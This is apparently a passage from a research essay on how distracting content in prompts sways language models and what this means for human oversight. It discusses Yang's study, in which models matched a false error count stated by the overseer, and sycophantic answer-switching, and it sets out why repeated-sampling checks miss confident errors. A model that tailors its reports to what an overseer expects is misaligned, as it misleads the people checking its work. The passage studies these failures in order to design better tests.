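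Inconsistent answers suggest which questions a distractor could affect. GPT-5.4's accuracy changed most on questions where its answers already varied. But low error-incoherence isn't evidence that a model has resisted its context, because a distractor can also make a model more consistent. If a misleading hint makes the second model in the example choose its usual wrong answer 95% of the time, its accuracy and error-incoherence both fall from 50% to 5%.

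Combining several answers to the same question can correct errors that vary from answer to answer, but not an error that the distractor causes almost every time. When Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 answers from o4-mini, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. Voting over 20 answers recovered much of the accuracy that code-davinci-002 lost on GSM-IC, so many of the errors the distractors caused must have varied from answer to answer.

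### An overseer who supplies the wrong number

On a hard task, the distractor may come from the overseer, who is more likely to hold a wrong view of the answer if they can't solve the problem. Models accepted false theorems more often when they couldn't solve the original problem. The overseer also can't easily tell whether an answer is sound or was swayed by the distractor.

One proposed remedy is to have a second model look for mistakes, but that model can be misled too. In *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, Dekun Yang (2026), who worked on none of the earlier studies by a Yang, asked six models to list the grammatical errors in 123 short passages from learners' essays. Each passage had three to seven errors. Some prompts gave no error count, some gave the correct count, and others gave a count that was two too high or two too low.

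Changing the stated number from the low figure to the high one, a difference of four, had these effects:

| Model | Average change in reported errors |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.1 |

GPT-5.4 is much newer than GPT-4o, but its answers matched the number in the prompt almost as closely. Both models reported exactly the high figure every time they received it. The Gemini models hardly changed their answers, but they reported too few errors with every prompt, so Yang does not count this as evidence of robustness.

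One passage contained four errors, including the word "theirselves". When the prompt did not say how many errors there were, GPT-4o reported only "theirselves". When told that there were six, it reported six but still missed the other three real errors. Of the five it added, four were about spacing before punctuation and one was about an article. On another passage with four errors, Claude Haiku 4.5 listed 11 when the prompt gave no number and two when told that there were two.

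The prompt stated these numbers as facts, so they weren't irrelevant in the way that a slot machine's number is. The models may have been following instructions, and Yang's design can't separate that from anchoring. On 83 passages where the models also wrote out corrections, supplying the true number raised the score for matching the count by an average of 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, but raised the score for making the right corrections by only 0.04. Either way, an overseer who states an expected number and then checks whether the model found that many would see agreement without much better proofreading.

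Yang found this failure in capable models but did not compare easy and hard passages, so the study does not show whether the failure gets worse with difficulty. Proofreading a few sentences is also far simpler than reviewing a long proof or a legal analysis.

### Using uncertainty as a warning

An overseer who can't check every answer could ask the model each question several times and examine those that get different answers. This works well for scattered errors. If a model is equally likely to give the right answer or one wrong answer, five attempts will include both answers 94% of the time. But if a distractor makes the wrong answer 95% likely, there is a 77% chance that all five attempts will give it, and the check will miss the error.

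Models do make confident errors of this kind. In the study that compared sycophancy with doubt, they sometimes switched to a wrong option even on questions they had earlier answered the same way every time. Stated confidence is no more reliable, since adding Shakespeare's plays to the context raised Qwen3-32B's confidence in reasoning that had not changed.

A better check would vary the input as well as repeat the question. The overseer could sample some answers with the full input and others with one passage removed, then check whether the answers change. This could expose a distractor that causes the same mistake every time. It would also flag every passage that properly affects the answer, so someone would still have to judge relevance, which may be the hard part of the task. It can't catch mistakes the model would make without any distractor.

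### Inconsistency on questions that people find easy

A model can score highly on an easy test and still give unstable answers. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four closely related versions. On the main measure, a model passes a family only if it answers all four versions correctly across repeated attempts (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*).

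The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. On the stricter measure they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Much of that gap is expected because the stricter measure requires several correct answers. A model with an independent 97% chance on each of four questions gets all four right only 89% of the time, and the exam requires more than four correct answers. A single-try score of 97% therefore doesn't mean that the model has mastered 97% of the questions.

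The questions are easy for people but not necessarily for models. Kelly and colleagues built each family from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong in four attempts, and 73% of the wrong answers came from errors in visual perception. The exam also adds no distractors. It does show that a test on which models score 97% can still contain questions that they answer inconsistently. A distractor's effect would be easiest to see on those questions, but a single run can't identify them.

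### Tests that would measure the hard cases directly

A tester can avoid extrapolating from easy tasks by using hard ones whose answers the tester knows and the model can't easily find. The AIMO competition's organisers, for example, provide newly published olympiad problems along with symbolic versions, from which they can generate new variants. The competition's present labels cover only problems that a model always solves, but the same material could supply problems that it solves a third or half of the time. A tester can also use a generator like GSM-DC's and make the problems long enough to be hard.

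Each question should appear in matched versions that differ only in the distractor. Yang's prompts are a good example because the passage stayed fixed and only one number changed. Longer distractors also need a control version with neutral text of the same length. Hard and easy questions should get the same kinds of distractor equally often, or the test will repeat the problem with the MATH rewrites.

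Repeated sampling then lets a tester compare log-odds shifts at different levels of difficulty. To find out whether a stronger model's advantage over a weaker one is the same on hard questions as on easy ones, a tester could give both models 200 questions of each kind, running each question 20 times with the distractor and 20 times without it, for 32,000 answers in all.

If clean accuracy is about 40% on the hard questions and 90% on the easy ones, this test would usually detect a difference of about 0.35 in log-odds between the two advantages. If clean accuracy on the easy questions is 99%, the difference would have to be about 0.9 to be detected as reliably. The easy group should therefore be only moderately easy. These figures treat all answers as independent and assume that a distractor shifts every question in a group equally. Real questions vary, so a tester with a fixed budget should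 generally add questions before adding runs.

The same data could test extrapolation directly. Before running the hard questions, the tester could use each model's shift on the easy ones to predict its accuracy on the hard ones with the distractor. In the earlier example, the prediction would be 30.7%. If several models scored well below their predictions, the size of the shortfall would show how much easy tests overstate robustness.

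A final experiment would test whether an overseer can catch the mistakes a model makes when a distractor is present. Reviewers who don't know the answers would see solutions written with and without a distractor and say which ones they trust. The tester, who knows the answers, could then count how many of the wrong solutions written with a distractor the reviewers accepted.
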